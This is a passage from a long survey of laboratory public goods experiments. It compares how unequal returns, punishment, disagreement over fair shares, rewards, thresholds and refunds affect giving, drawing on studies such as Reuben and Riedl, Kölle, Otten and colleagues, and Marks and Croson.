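Differences in what players knew do not by themselves explain the conflicting results. Kölle's players knew everyone's type, contributions and earnings in both treatments, yet unequal capability raised giving and unequal valuation did not. Information may still matter in combination with other differences. The Konstanz players knew exactly how many members had each return, while the Sri Lankan players knew only that returns differed. In Jena, though, players gave more when they were told how many members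 were of each type.

Differences in the total return do not fully explain the conflicting results either, because the Konstanz and Sri Lankan experiments both kept it roughly constant and found changes in opposite directions. In the Cologne experiment, however, a group with one member who valued the good more had a higher total return than a uniform group, which may have concealed some of the harm from inequality.

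The kind of inequality seems to explain the results better. Giving did not fall significantly in the two cases where full cooperation would leave everyone with equal earnings. Where full cooperation would leave some members much better off than others, giving fell in Konstanz and did not rise in Cologne despite the higher total return. The Sri Lankan result is an exception, but it is too fragile to be strong evidence against this pattern. According to Fischbacher and colleagues' summary, Zelmer's 2003 meta-analysis of public goods experiments also found that unequal returns reduced giving only weakly, while unequal endowments reduced it strongly.

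Barr and colleagues also list Reuben and Riedl's *Enforcement of Contribution Norms in Public Good Games with Heterogeneous Populations* (2013) as evidence that unequal returns increase giving. But Reuben and Riedl report that all their groups drifted towards free-riding when members could not punish one another, and that stable differences between groups emerged only when they could.

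## A member who gains by giving alone

In the Cologne experiment, members with a return of 1.5 would have earned the most by giving all 20 tokens in every round, but they gave about 16. Reuben and Riedl had found a similar shortfall in Amsterdam, in the first experiment to compare Olson's privileged groups with ordinary ones. Their high-return members seemed to hold tokens back when others gave little, even though every token they kept cost them money.

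### One player with a return above 1

The experiment put 81 participants in groups of three that stayed together for ten rounds. Each member received 20 tokens per round. In normal groups, everyone had a return of 0.5. In privileged groups, one randomly chosen member had a return of 1.5 for the whole game and the other two had 0.5. Players knew every member's return but never learned who the others were. In some groups, members could punish each other as well as contribute.

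As in Cologne, all three members earn 30 tokens if the high-return member gives everything and the others give nothing. The high-return member gets 1.5 × 20 tokens from the project, while each low-return member keeps 20 and gets 0.5 × 20 from it. Neither self-interest nor a dislike of unequal earnings explains why a high-return member would keep a token.

### Giving without punishment

When members could not punish, the eight privileged groups gave an average of 26.04 tokens per group each round, and the seven normal groups gave 12.63. High-return members gave 17.03 on average. Low-return members gave 4.50 each, about the same as the 4.21 given by members of normal groups, so having a partner who gave nearly everything neither raised nor lowered their giving.

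The table shows average contributions in selected rounds, from Reuben and Riedl's 2007 version of the paper.

| Round | High-return member | Each low-return member | Each member of a normal group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.6 | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| 3 | 16.5 | 5.6 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 17.9 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 13.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 |
| 9 | 18.8 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 20.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

By the last round, privileged groups gave almost exactly what selfish players would have given. Over the whole game, they fell 34 tokens per round short of the maximum of 60, and low-return members kept about 31 of those 34. The high-return members' restraint is surprising, but it reduced contributions much less than ordinary free-riding did.

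Olson expected the member who gains most to pay more than a proportionate share of the cost. In Amsterdam this was only slightly true, since high-return members supplied 65 percent of the tokens and received 60 percent of what the project paid out. They earned 42.0 tokens per round, while their low-return partners earned 28.5. Even the low-return members earned more than members of normal groups, who earned 22.1.

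Kölle's later experiment in Cologne is close to a replication. It used the same group size, endowment and returns, but each participant played both with and without punishment. The next table compares the groups' total contributions per round. The Cologne totals are sums of the members' average contributions.

| | Amsterdam | Cologne |
|---|---|---|
| Normal groups, no punishment | 12.6 | 28.5 |
| Privileged groups, no punishment | 26.0 | 28.7 |
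| Normal groups, with punishment | 47.2 | 49.5 |
| Privileged groups, with punishment | 37.1 | 38.6 |

Three of the four rows agree closely between the cities. In the fourth, normal groups without punishment gave more than twice as much in Cologne as in Amsterdam, which is why a high-return member seemed to double giving in Amsterdam and make no difference in Cologne. All 21 Amsterdam players in these normal groups took part in a single session, so an unusually uncooperative set of people could have lowered the figure. Both results are compatible with the simpler claim that one member with a return above 1 keeps giving from collapsing, and so makes little difference where it would not have collapsed anyway.

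### Losing money to put pressure on others

The high-return members in Amsterdam held back about 3 tokens per round, and each token held back left every member of the three-person group 0.5 tokens worse off. Over ten rounds, this reduced each high-return member's earnings by about 15 tokens and the group's total earnings by about 45.

Reuben and Riedl interpret this as conditional cooperation, with high-return members in effect punishing the others for giving little. In their regression, high-return members gave more after rounds when the low-return members had given more (p = 0.033). A simpler comparison in the 2007 version similarly shows that low-return members had given less before rounds when the high-return member held something back than before rounds when that member gave everything (p = 0.034).

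The timing suggests that high-return members withheld tokens more to put pressure on their partners than out of resentment. In the last round all eight high-return members gave everything, although their partners had given only 1.3 tokens each in the round before. Members acting out of anger would have had the most reason to withhold then, but there was no later round in which withholding could change their partners' behaviour.

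Such pressure can make sense as an investment. The high-return member loses 0.5 by withholding a token but gains 1.5 from each token a low-return member gives, so withholding one is worthwhile if the others later give over a third of a token more as a result. It is harder to see why low-return members would yield. The regression implies that an extra token from one of them raised the high-return member's contribution in the next round by at most 0.75 tokens. That is worth less than 0.4 to the low-return member, who gave up 0.5 to get it, so yielding left them worse off unless the other low-return member also gave more in response. Low-return members' contributions kept falling.

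Olson doubted that such a threat would be credible, but some members did carry it out. The threat was weak because the others had little to gain by giving in.

The evidence for this account comes from eight people. The regression uses several observations from each of them, and its only explanatory variables are the low-return members' previous giving and a marker for the last round. Part of the correlation could therefore reflect lasting differences between groups. For example, if a confused high-return member happened to have partners who gave little, the regression would show the same pattern even if no one had reacted to anyone else.

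It also seems that only a minority withheld tokens in any one round. For round 7, the average of 13.5 and the standard deviation in the 2007 version fit just one set of whole-number contributions: five high-return members gave 20 tokens, one gave 8 and two gave nothing. The same calculation shows that in each of rounds 3 and 8, six of the eight gave all 20 tokens, which was the choice that paid them best.

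### Spite and mistakes

Saijo and Nakamura (1995), in *The "Spite" Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments*, had earlier found that people held back when every member's best choice was to give. The shortfall from the maximum contribution was at least as large as the amount people gave when their best choice was to free-ride. Saijo and Nakamura attributed this to spite, meaning that players cared more about their ranking in the group than about how much they earned.

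This explanation works in their game because all members have the same return. If everyone has a return of 1.5, a player who keeps a token loses 0.5 while each of the others loses 1.5, so the player gains 1 relative to each of them. In a privileged group with returns of 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5, all three members lose 0.5 when the high-return member keeps a token. That member's rank does not change, so a player who cares about rank has nothing to gain by withholding.

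Reuben and Riedl point out that spite does not explain why a high-return member's withholding should depend on what the low-return members had given. A member who enjoyed seeing others lose money might withhold, paying 0.5 to take 0.5 from each of two people. But spite is also hard to reconcile with the last round, when a spiteful player could still have done harm and nobody did.

Mistakes are harder to rule out. For a member with a return above 1, any error looks like withholding, just as errors look like generosity in the usual game. Finding that these members gave significantly less than 20 tokens therefore doesn't show whether they were confused or deliberately applying pressure. But confusion alone would not make giving fall and then recover. High-return members gave 18.6 tokens in the first round, so they would have had to become more confused after that round and then less confused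 later.

Palfrey and Prisbrey's working paper offers a benchmark for how often players keep tokens by mistake. Their players kept only 4 percent of the tokens that were worth more if given, whereas high-return members kept about 15 percent in Amsterdam and 20 percent in Cologne. One possible reason for the difference is that returns in the earlier games were private and changed with every decision. A player whose partners gave little could not tell whether they were free-riding, and had no fixed role from which to put pressure on them. In Amsterdam and Cologne, everyone knew who stood to gain from giving, and the roles stayed the same.

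But two other comparisons weaken that explanation. Palfrey and Prisbrey's 4 percent includes many decisions in which the return was far above 1.5 and the right choice was more obvious. And when they repeated the design in Barcelona, around a third of the students tended to withhold tokens even when giving paid, although returns again changed at random. So people sometimes withhold at a loss even without fixed and public returns, though withholding may need such returns to work as a message. An experiment could test this by giving players a return of 1.5 throughout and varying only whether the others know it.

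### When members could also punish

In each round, members of the other Amsterdam groups (six of each kind) saw what everyone had given and could then spend up to 10 tokens punishing each of the others, at the same price as in Cologne.

For a high-return member, punishment is a better way to respond to free-riding than withholding contributions. Withholding takes 2 tokens from the others for every token it costs the member, and both of them lose even if only one has been free-riding. Punishment takes 3 tokens for every token it costs and can target one person. High-return members accordingly gave somewhat more when they could punish (18.43 tokens), and their contributions were no longer significantly related to what the others had given in the previous round (p = 0.789).

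In Amsterdam, punishment raised total giving by 34.56 tokens in normal groups but by only 11.04 in privileged ones. With punishment, normal groups gave 47.19 tokens and privileged groups gave 37.08. That gap was not statistically significant with only 12 groups (p = 0.120), but it is probably real, because privileged groups also gave about 10 tokens less in Cologne, where there were 31 groups. The Amsterdam gap came from the low-return members of privileged groups, who gave 9.32 tokens each, while members of normal groups gave 15.73 (p = 0.033).

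Reuben and Riedl give two reasons. The first is that punishment in privileged groups was poorly aimed. High-return members punished slightly more than others did, but how much they punished a low-return member hardly depended on what that member had given. The exception was that they punished far less when everyone had given everything. Low-return members punished people who gave less than they did, and in the early rounds they also seem to have punished the high-return member just for having the high return. In normal groups, members punished someone less if that person had given more than the group's third member. High-return members nearly always gave the most, but others did not punish them less for it.

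Second, free riders in privileged groups responded less to punishment. According to the paper's estimates, when the other two members gave average amounts, a punished member who had given nothing gave nearly 10 tokens more in the next round in a normal group, but about 5 more in a privileged one. A low-return member may see the punishment as undeserved if they think giving nothing is fair because everyone then earns 30.

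Badly aimed punishment and weak responses may explain why low-return members of privileged groups never caught up with members of normal groups, but they don't explain why most of the gap was there from the start. In the first round, before anyone had been punished, members of normal groups gave 12.83 tokens and low-return members of privileged groups gave 6.50. That difference of 6.3 tokens is almost the same as the average difference over all ten rounds. The low-return members must have come to the game with a different idea of what they owed, or of what the others would punish.

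High-return members punished low-return members who held back. Inequity aversion can explain why the low-return members held back, but it implies that high-return members had no reason to punish them, since making them give would only widen the gap in earnings.

| Average earnings per round | No punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| High-return member | 42.0 | 52.4 |
| Each low-return member | 28.5 | 24.2 |
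| Average in privileged groups | 33.0 | 33.6 |
| Average in normal groups | 22.1 | 23.7 |

Punishment moved money from the low-return members to the high-return member but barely raised the total. It also reversed the pattern Olson had predicted. High-return members now supplied half the tokens and received 60 percent of what the project paid. Low-return members earned about as much as people in normal groups, so they no longer benefited from having a high-return partner.

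### Gifts that cost the giver something

Low-return members may have given so little because a contribution from someone with a return of 1.5 does not look like a favour. Glöckner, Irlenbusch and colleagues (2009), in *Leading with(out) Sacrifice?*, tested this idea with teams in which one member had a stronger incentive to contribute than the others. Contributing was still a sacrifice for this strong player in one setting and the dominant strategy in the other. The other members were more inclined to cooperate when the strong player was making a sacrifice.

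This fits the view that people repay a gift according to what it cost the giver. A member who gives 20 tokens loses 2 if their return is 0.9 per token and gains 2 if it is 1.1. A low-return partner receives the same amount in both cases. If the partner responds more to the member who loses tokens, the difference must come from how the gift looks or from what the partner expects the giver to earn.

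Expected earnings can matter a great deal when the two returns being compared are further apart. Suppose two members of a group of three have a return of 0.5 and everyone gives 20 tokens. The third member earns 54 tokens with a return of 0.9 and 90 with a return of 1.5, while the other two earn 30 each either way. If those two dislike inequality, they would give less when the third member's return is 1.5, even if they never thought about that member's motives.

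Kölle's results show that a member who profits from giving can lead others to give, provided that those others gain enough from the member's giving too. The more capable members in Cologne also profited from every token they gave, yet their partners gave much more than the partners of members who merely valued the good more.

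## Punishment and disagreement over fair shares

Punishment raised giving less in privileged groups than in normal ones, possibly because low-return members thought it fair to give nothing. Members of any group with unequal returns can disagree about fair shares, even if nobody gains by giving alone. Researchers have often blamed such disagreement for weak cooperation. Otten, Buskens and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Heterogeneous groups cooperate in public good problems despite normative disagreements* by comparing groups whose members agreed about fair shares with groups whose members did not.

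### Equal contributions or equal earnings

The experiment put people in groups of three and gave each member 20 tokens per round. One member had a return of 0.75 and the other two had 0.50. People tend to propose two rules for such a group. Under the equal-contributions rule, all three give the same number of tokens. Under the equal-earnings rule, the high-return member gives more, so that everyone ends the round with the same amount.

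To see how much more, let H be the high-return member's contribution and L the contribution of each low-return member. The high-return member earns an extra 0.25 from every token in the project, so earnings are equal when

H − L = 0.25 × (H + 2L)

which simplifies to H = 2L. The table shows what members earn under each rule and in some other cases.

| High-return member gives | Each low-return member gives | High-return member earns | Each low-return member earns | Group total |
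|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| 20 | 0 | 15 | 30 | 75 |
| 15 | 10 | 31.25 | 27.5 | 86.25 |
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| 20 | 20 | 45 | 30 | 105 |

The low-return members earn 30 tokens whether everyone gives 20 or they give only 10 each. If both raise their contributions from 10 to 20, each gives up 10 tokens and gets back 0.50 × 20, which is also 10. Choosing equal earnings over full contributions therefore lowers the high-return member's earnings by 15 tokens and leaves the low-return members' earnings unchanged.

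Each low-return member still has a selfish reason to give only 10. If one gives 20 and the other gives 10, the first earns 25 and the second earns 35. A low-return member who contributes in full therefore risks the other holding back, and gains no extra money if both contribute in full.

### Groups that agree and groups that disagree

Otten and colleagues recruited 192 participants in Utrecht, almost all of them students. Before assigning returns, they asked each participant how much the high-return and low-return members of a group ought to give. Nearly all the answers lay between the two rules. About a fifth of participants thought everyone should give 20, another fifth wanted 20 from the high-return member and 10 from each of the others, and a further fifth favoured 15 and 10. Otten and colleagues treat 15 and 10 as a mixture of the two rules, but it also matches giving in proportion to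 one's return, since the high return (0.75) is one and a half times the low return (0.50).

The researchers then ranked people by how much more each person thought a high-return member should give, and used the ranking to form 64 groups. The members furthest apart on this question differed by an average of 1.2 tokens in the agreeing groups and 7.7 in the disagreeing groups. Each group played ten rounds in which members could pay 1 token to take 3 away from another member. Nobody learned what the others thought or how the researchers had formed the groups.

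High-return members gave 15.74 tokens on average and low-return members gave 12.93, so actual behaviour was closer to equal contributions than to equal earnings. Members of disagreeing groups gave about 0.6 tokens more than members of agreeing groups, but the difference was not significant. The standard error for groups implies a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.4 tokens less to 2.6 tokens more. Disagreement is therefore unlikely to have reduced giving by much more than a tenth, but the experiment could have missed a smaller reduction.

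Members' average view of a fair share predicted a group's giving much better than their disagreement did. The correlation between this average and the group's average contributions was above 0.8 in the early rounds and averaged 0.66 over all ten. Otten and colleagues concluded that mixed groups give less than they could mainly because many members think it fair to give less. They did not assign groups to high or low average views, so this conclusion has weaker support than the finding about disagreement.

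Members also seem to have tolerated rules other than their own. They rarely punished a low-return member who gave at least 10 tokens, enough to satisfy the equal-earnings rule if the high-return member gives 20, but they punished high-return members who gave only 10 and free riders of either type. A low-return member could therefore follow either rule without much risk of punishment.

### Are views about fairness self-serving?

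Otten and colleagues found little sign of the pattern one might expect, in which low-return members favour equal earnings and high-return members favour equal contributions. People first answered the questions before they knew their returns, so those answers could hardly have revealed the pattern, but the researchers asked again after the ten rounds.

By then, low-return members thought on average that a high-return member should give 4.8 tokens more than a low-return one, while high-return members thought 3.4 more. Before the game, the same people's averages had been 3.7 and 4.1. Both averages moved slightly toward self-interest, but the two types' views about what each should give did not differ significantly.

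People had limited reason to notice that they disagreed. When the researchers offered a small payment for correctly guessing the other members' views, about 60 percent of people guessed that the others shared their exact view. Someone who sees a low-return partner give 10 tokens may take this as ordinary caution, but might resent it more if the partner had announced that 10 was all they owed. Otten and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement might have done harm if members had known about it, or if returns had been more unequal.

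### What happens without punishment

All the groups in Utrecht could punish, so the experiment did not test whether disagreement lowers giving when members cannot punish one another. This gap is important because the usual explanation for why disagreement lowers giving is that conditional cooperators cut back when they think others are breaking a fair rule. Punishment may have kept them from cutting back by making it expensive to give less. The experiment also cannot show how much punishment raised giving.

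Reuben and Riedl's 2013 experiment on contribution norms provides evidence on the effect of punishment, but not on whether disagreement matters without it. The 210 participants played ten rounds in groups of three, either with or without punishment. One treatment used the same returns as the Utrecht experiment. In two others, one member had 40 tokens and the other two had 20 each, while everyone had a return of 0.50. The table shows average contributions in tokens, first for the advantaged member and then for each of the other two.

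| What differed | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.2 each | 16.2 each |
| Return | 9.9 / 8.6 | 14.6 / 12.2 |
| Endowment, but nobody could give more than 20 | 9.4 / 6.8 | 15.3 / 15.7 |
| Endowment, and everyone could give all of it | 9.1 / 7.5 | 28.3 / 15.4 |

Punishment raised low-return members' contributions by only 3.6 tokens, which was not quite significant (p = 0.074), compared with 12 tokens in groups with equal returns. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of group. The 21 players with equal returns and no punishment gave 4.21 tokens on average, exactly as much as the 21 players in the normal groups of Reuben and Riedl's earlier experiment, so they are probably the same unusually uncooperative people. Their low contributions also make the first column weaker evidence that unequal returns increase giving.

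Extra contributions do not necessarily make a group richer, because punishment also costs money. Its price here is the same as in Utrecht. The next table shows estimated average earnings per member per round, based on the contributions and punishment that Reuben and Riedl report.

| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Equal returns, all rounds | 22.1 | 24.0 |
| Equal returns, last five rounds | 21.1 | 25.2 |
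| Unequal returns, all rounds | 26.8 | 24.8 |
| Unequal returns, last five rounds | 25.3 | 25.2 |

When returns were unequal, punishment cost more over the whole game than the additional giving was worth, though the two were about equal in the later rounds. With punishment, low-return members gave more but earned less, averaging about 22.7 tokens instead of 24.9, which could make them see punishment as serving the high-return member. These estimates are rough because only seven groups played without punishment and ten with it.

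### Which rule members enforce

When Reuben and Riedl allowed punishment, everyone gave everything in at least five rounds in four of the 10 groups with unequal returns and five of the 11 groups with no inequality. In the other six groups with unequal returns, high-return members gave 11.7 tokens on average and low-return members gave 8.7.

Reuben and Riedl inferred from whom these members punished that each type was enforcing the rule that suited it. They assumed that people punish others for giving less than some multiple of the punisher's own contribution, and looked for the multiple that best fitted the data. High-return members punished low-return members as if both types should give the same amount, while low-return members punished as if high-return members should give twice as much, which would equalise earnings.

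Members with different endowments, by contrast, mostly enforced the same rule. When the richer member could give all 40 tokens, both richer and poorer members punished as if that member should give about twice as much as the others. People seem to agree more readily that someone should give more because they have more money than because they gain more from the good.

A separate questionnaire fits this interpretation. Reuben and Riedl asked 225 students who had not taken part in the experiment what would be fair. Among those who considered a group with no inequality, 59 percent thought it fair for everyone to contribute the maximum, compared with 31 percent of those who considered a group with unequal returns. They also asked what two members should give if the third had given less than the maximum. For unequal returns, 29 percent of the answers would equalize earnings, 24 percent would make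 contributions proportional to returns and 16 percent would make contributions equal.

The finding that each type enforced its own preferred rule is fragile. It comes from only 18 people, and when Reuben and Riedl included the groups that had cooperated fully, low-return members' punishment looked more like enforcement of equal contributions. The finding also doesn't directly contradict the Utrecht result, because people may describe fairness impartially in a questionnaire and still become stricter about the other type's contributions when their own money is at stake.

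### When members can retaliate

In both experiments, members did not learn who had punished them, and each round ended after a single punishment stage. Someone who felt unfairly punished could take revenge in a later round, but would have to guess who had punished them. These rules make it easier to study which contributions people punish, but they also suppress retaliation.

In *Normative Conflict & Feuds* (2011; journal version 2012), Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening studied feuds, which they define as a series of punishments in which each side responds to the other. Members of a group in their experiment disagreed over fair shares because they gained unequally from the public good. Punishment was much more likely to trigger counter-punishment and start a feud when there were conflicting rules about fair shares. The possibility of a feud helped to sustain contributions, but the cost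 of feuding cancelled the gain.

The Utrecht group's payoffs show how easily this can happen. Each extra token contributed adds 0.75 tokens to the players' total earnings, while each punishment point removes 4. A punishment point therefore raises total earnings only if it leads to more than five extra tokens of contributions. If the punished player retaliates with one point, more than ten extra tokens are needed.

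Nikiforakis and colleagues also let players earn the high return by doing better than others in an earlier task. These players may feel entitled to their advantage and object more strongly to giving extra than players who received the high return by chance, as happened in Utrecht and in Reuben and Riedl's experiment. Feuds might therefore be less common when luck determines who gets the high return.

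### Agreement on a rule that wastes some of the gains

Gangadharan, Nikiforakis and Villeval (2017), in *Normative conflict and the limits of self-governance in heterogeneous populations*, let players talk to and reward one another, but not punish. They put 246 students in Lyon into groups of six for 20 rounds and gave each student 20 tokens per round. In uniform groups, everyone had a return of 0.3. In mixed groups, three members had a return of 0.4 and three had 0.2, with the higher return going to those who had done better in an encryption task.

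These returns create a sharper conflict than those in Utrecht. If everyone gives 20 tokens, high-return members earn 48 each and low-return members earn 24. If high-return members give 20 and low-return members give 5, everyone earns 30. Low-return members therefore lose 6 tokens by moving from equal earnings to full contributions, whereas in Utrecht they lost nothing.

Members' views were also more self-serving than in Utrecht. Low-return members agreed more with equal earnings than high-return members did, averaging 5.1 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale (p = 0.006). High-return members tended to agree more with equal contributions, but that difference was only weakly significant. Views may have been more self-serving because returns were more unequal or because players had earned their returns.

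In some groups, members could chat online before rounds 1, 6, 11 and 16. Gangadharan and colleagues found that chat had a much larger effect on uniform groups.

| | Average contribution without chat | Average contribution with chat | Groups with chat that reached full efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform groups | 5.4 | 19.6 | 6 of 6 |
| Mixed groups | 7.0 | about 12.4 | 4 of 17 |

Sixteen of the 17 mixed groups settled on a stable rule, but most chose equal earnings or a compromise between equality and efficiency. This fits the Utrecht finding that how much people think it is fair to give matters more than whether they disagree. A group can cooperate well under its chosen rule and still earn much less than it could have.

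Rewards could have removed most of this conflict. Each reward cost the sender 0.5 tokens and gave the recipient 1.5, up to a limit. If everyone had contributed fully and high-return members had used their rewards to compensate the others, all six could have earned about 43 tokens each. But members mostly spread their rewards equally among high- and low-return members, so high-return members did not compensate low-return members for contributing more.

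### Rewards compared with punishment

Another laboratory experiment compared rewards with punishment in groups whose members had unequal returns from the public good. Rewards raised both contributions and efficiency, while punishment raised neither. All members were willing to reward cooperators. But high-return members punished people who had done nothing to deserve it, and low-return members avoided punishing other low-return members who gave little.

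The increase in contributions is stronger evidence for rewards than the increase in efficiency, because a reward that is worth more to the recipient than it costs the sender raises total earnings even if it changes nobody's contribution. In Lyon, giving still fell over time in groups that had rewards but no chat. That experiment had no groups without rewards, so it cannot show whether giving would have fallen faster without them. The researchers also changed players' identifying numbers every round, which made it harder to return a favour.

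Punishment failed to raise giving in the direct comparison, whereas Reuben and Riedl found that it raised giving significantly among high-return members and almost significantly among low-return members. The results conflict less for low-return members, who also responded weakly to punishment in Reuben and Riedl's experiment.

### When sanctions bring low-return members in

Low-return members seem most likely to accept punishment for contributions that are unfair by every common standard. In Utrecht, a low-return member who gave nothing broke both main fairness rules, while one who gave 10 tokens could claim to have followed one of them. Disagreement over which rule is fair matters less when the rules require the same behaviour. In Kölle's groups with a more capable member, equal contributions also produced equal earnings, which may be why punishment raised contributions close to the maximum.

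However, equal earnings do not guarantee that sanctions will work. Robbett designed her game so that high and low demanders would earn the same amount if each gave what was best for the group, yet punishment did not raise contributions. When players could see one another's types, some groups reached the best outcome. In others, high demanders refused to give more than the group average, even after the others punished them. Members who value the good more can also resist sanctions.

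When Robbett hid how much each player valued the good, group members punished only obvious free riders. Someone who contributed half their tokens could be a low demander doing what was best for the group or a high demander acting selfishly, so punishing them risked penalizing a player who had not been selfish.

Hidden endowments have a similar effect. De Geest and Kingsley, in *Norm Enforcement with Incomplete Information*, studied groups in which two members had 30 tokens and two had 10. When members could see one another's endowments, they enforced a rule that everyone should contribute all their tokens. When they could not, they expected about 10 tokens from each person, so richer members could pass as poorer ones by giving that amount. Punishment still prevented contributions from collapsing, because a low endowment did not excuse giving nothing.

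Hidden endowments may also explain why, in *Endowment heterogeneity and peer punishment in a public good experiment*, punishment raised contributions when endowments were equal but not when they differed. De Geest and Kingsley point out that the experiment had no unequal groups with visible endowments, so it cannot show whether inequality or the lack of information made punishment less effective.

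Retaliation is most likely when a punished member can strike back and believes they have already given a fair share. The experiments support this only in part, because none varied both members' views of a fair share and their ability to retaliate. Timing may also matter. Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair found that mixed groups were less likely to reach agreements when members had been able to punish one another before they could talk. Members who want to bring in low-return partners may therefore do better to agree on what each should give before they start to enforce it.

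## Thresholds, refunds and pledges that bind only if others join

In the linear game, a gift costs its giver the same whether or not others give, and anyone can break an agreement about fair shares. Under other rules, what happens to one member's gift depends on what the others do. A project may go ahead only if it raises enough money, and an organiser may refund the gifts if it doesn't. Members may also make pledges that take effect only if others join.

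### A project that needs a set amount

A threshold public good pays nothing until total contributions reach a set amount. Suppose four members have 10 tokens each and a project needs 20. If the members contribute at least 20, the project pays each high-return member 14 tokens and each low-return member 6, the same as 20 tokens would have paid them in the linear game with returns of 0.7 and 0.3. Tokens beyond the first 20 add nothing.

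| Each high-return member gives | Each low-return member gives | Each high-return member earns | Each low-return member earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 0 | 14 | 16 |
| 7 | 3 | 17 | 13 |
| 5 | 5 | 19 | 11 |
| 4 | 6 | 20 | 10 |

Every row is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no member could earn more by changing only their own contribution. In the first row, nobody has enough tokens to fund the project alone. In the other rows, a member who held back one token would keep that token, but the project would go unfunded.

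The second row shows that a threshold removes a temptation the high-return pair face in the linear game, where either of them could earn more by leaving the other to give alone.

However, the threshold doesn't determine how much each member gives. No low-return member would give more than 6 tokens, so the high-return pair must supply at least 8 of the 20 and may supply all of them. They also have more to lose if the members cannot agree.

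### What a refund changes

Without a refund, members lose what they give if the project falls short. A high-return member who gives 7 tokens gains 7 if the project is completed and loses 7 if it isn't, so giving is worthwhile only if the others are more likely than not to supply the remaining 13. A high-return member who has to give all 10 tokens needs the chance that the others supply the rest to be above 71 percent. The risk is therefore greatest for the members who contribute the most.

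A refund removes this risk, because the member pays only if the project goes ahead, and then receives 14 tokens for a gift of 7 or 10. But everyone giving nothing is still an equilibrium, and each member can still hope that the others will cover the whole cost.

In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (1986), Robyn Dawes and his colleagues tested two reasons people might not give: fear that their contribution will be wasted and hope of a free ride. They offered some groups a refund if the project failed. In others, they took away the extra money that free riders would have earned if it succeeded, which raised giving more than the refund did. Isaac, Schmidtz and Walker (1989), however, found that groups reached the threshold more often with a refund than without one. Fear of wasting a contribution therefore seems to be part of the problem, but members who are sure of getting their money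 back may still wait for someone else to pay.

### How often groups reach the threshold

The most encouraging result is from Bagnoli and McKee's *Voluntary Contribution Games* (1991), in which groups of five funded the good 85.7 percent of the time. All members knew the threshold and one another's incomes and valuations, and they got their contributions back if the group fell short.

People outside the laboratory rarely know what a public good is worth to everyone else. In *The Effect of Incomplete Information in a Threshold Public Goods Experiment*, Marks and Croson (1999) tested whether this matters, using the same rules for refunds and surplus contributions. Students at Longwood College in Virginia played 25 rounds in fixed groups of five, with 55 tokens each per round. If a group gave at least 125 tokens, its members received 20, 30, 55, 65 and 80 cents. Each token kept was worth 1 cent,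 so the project was worth twice its cost.

In some groups, players knew all five valuations. In others, they knew only that the valuations added up to $2.50, and in the rest, each player knew only their own. The table gives the results for five groups in each condition.

| What members knew | Rounds in which the group funded the good | Lowest and highest group | Average group contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
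| All valuations | 48% | 36% and 68% | 123.5 |
| Their own and the sum | 56% | 32% and 76% | 124.7 |
| Only their own | 54% | 44% and 76% | 124.3 |

Hiding members' valuations from one another made no significant difference to the success rate, but the experiment had so few groups that it could have missed a moderate effect. A 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the group results runs from a 12-point fall to a 25-point rise.

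Groups fell short in about half the rounds even though they were willing to pay for the good, giving almost exactly 125 tokens on average. Only 4 to 6 percent of rounds ended in an equilibrium, so in most successful rounds the group either gave more than needed or included someone who paid more than the project was worth to them.

Groups that knew only the sum did not move closer to the target of 125 over time, while the other groups did. Marks and Croson warn from this that a little knowledge may be dangerous, but that seems too strong, because the groups that knew the sum started closer to the target. By the last round, according to the fitted trends, they were about 6.5 tokens away, compared with 7.6 for groups that knew everything and 4.5 for groups that knew only their own valuations.

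It is harder to explain why these groups succeeded so much less often than Bagnoli and McKee's. Both experiments had the same refunds, surplus rules, group size and full information, so the remaining possible explanations are the payoffs and the players. The height of the threshold can also greatly affect success. Marks and Croson report that Suleiman and Rapoport (1992) found success rates between 39 and 85 percent in groups with equal valuations, depending on the threshold. When Suleiman and Rapoport later gave members unequal endowments, the range was 12 to 80 percent.

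### Who pays for the project

Marks and Croson report how much each group gave but not how the members divided the cost, so their result doesn't show whether members with high valuations used the secrecy to pay less. A member who valued the project at 80 cents could have given 10 tokens and passed as someone who valued it at 20 cents.

Theory gives little guidance either. In an equilibrium that funds the good, the group gives exactly 125 tokens and nobody pays more than their own valuation, so the member with the highest valuation could pay anything from nothing to all 55 tokens. The next table applies three common ideas of fairness to these valuations.

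| Valuation in cents | Equal contributions | Contributions in proportion to valuation | Gains as equal as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | 10 | 0 |
| 30 | 25 | 15 | 3.75 |
| 55 | 25 | 27.5 | 28.75 |
| 65 | 25 | 32.5 | 38.75 |
| 80 | 25 | 40 | 53.75 |

The member with the highest valuation pays 20 percent of the cost under the first rule, 32 percent under the second and 43 percent under the third. With equal contributions, the member with the lowest valuation would pay 5 cents more than the project is worth to them, so they have reason to refuse.

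If members are willing to pay but unsure how the cost will be divided, someone could suggest a division. Croson and Marks (2001), in *The Effect of Recommended Contributions in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, tested non-binding suggestions. These made efficient provision significantly more likely when valuations differed, but had a less convincing effect when valuations were equal. This fits the idea that suggestions work by helping members predict what others will contribute, since an equal split is already obvious when everyone values the good equally.

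A recommendation has this effect because the threshold makes each share necessary. If every other member pays the recommended amount, the last one loses the project by not paying. In a linear game, a member would earn more by ignoring the same advice.

### Pledges that depend on the number of givers

Many public goods have no natural threshold, but members can create one through their pledges. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018) proposed a way to do this in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*. Each member either gives a fixed amount or gives nothing, and the procedure works as follows:

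1. Each member states the smallest number of givers, including themselves, at which they are willing to give. A member who doesn't want to give can name a number larger than the group.
2. The organiser finds the largest set of givers that satisfies the condition of everyone in it.
3. The members of that set give, and the others keep their tokens.

In the linear group with 10 tokens each and returns of 0.7 and 0.3, a high-return member gains if at least two people give, including themselves, since 0.7 × 20 is 14, more than the 10 they would otherwise keep. A low-return member gains only if all four give, since 0.3 × 30 is 9 and 0.3 × 40 is 12. If everyone states the smallest number of givers that benefits them, the high-return members say two, the low-return members say four, and all of them give.

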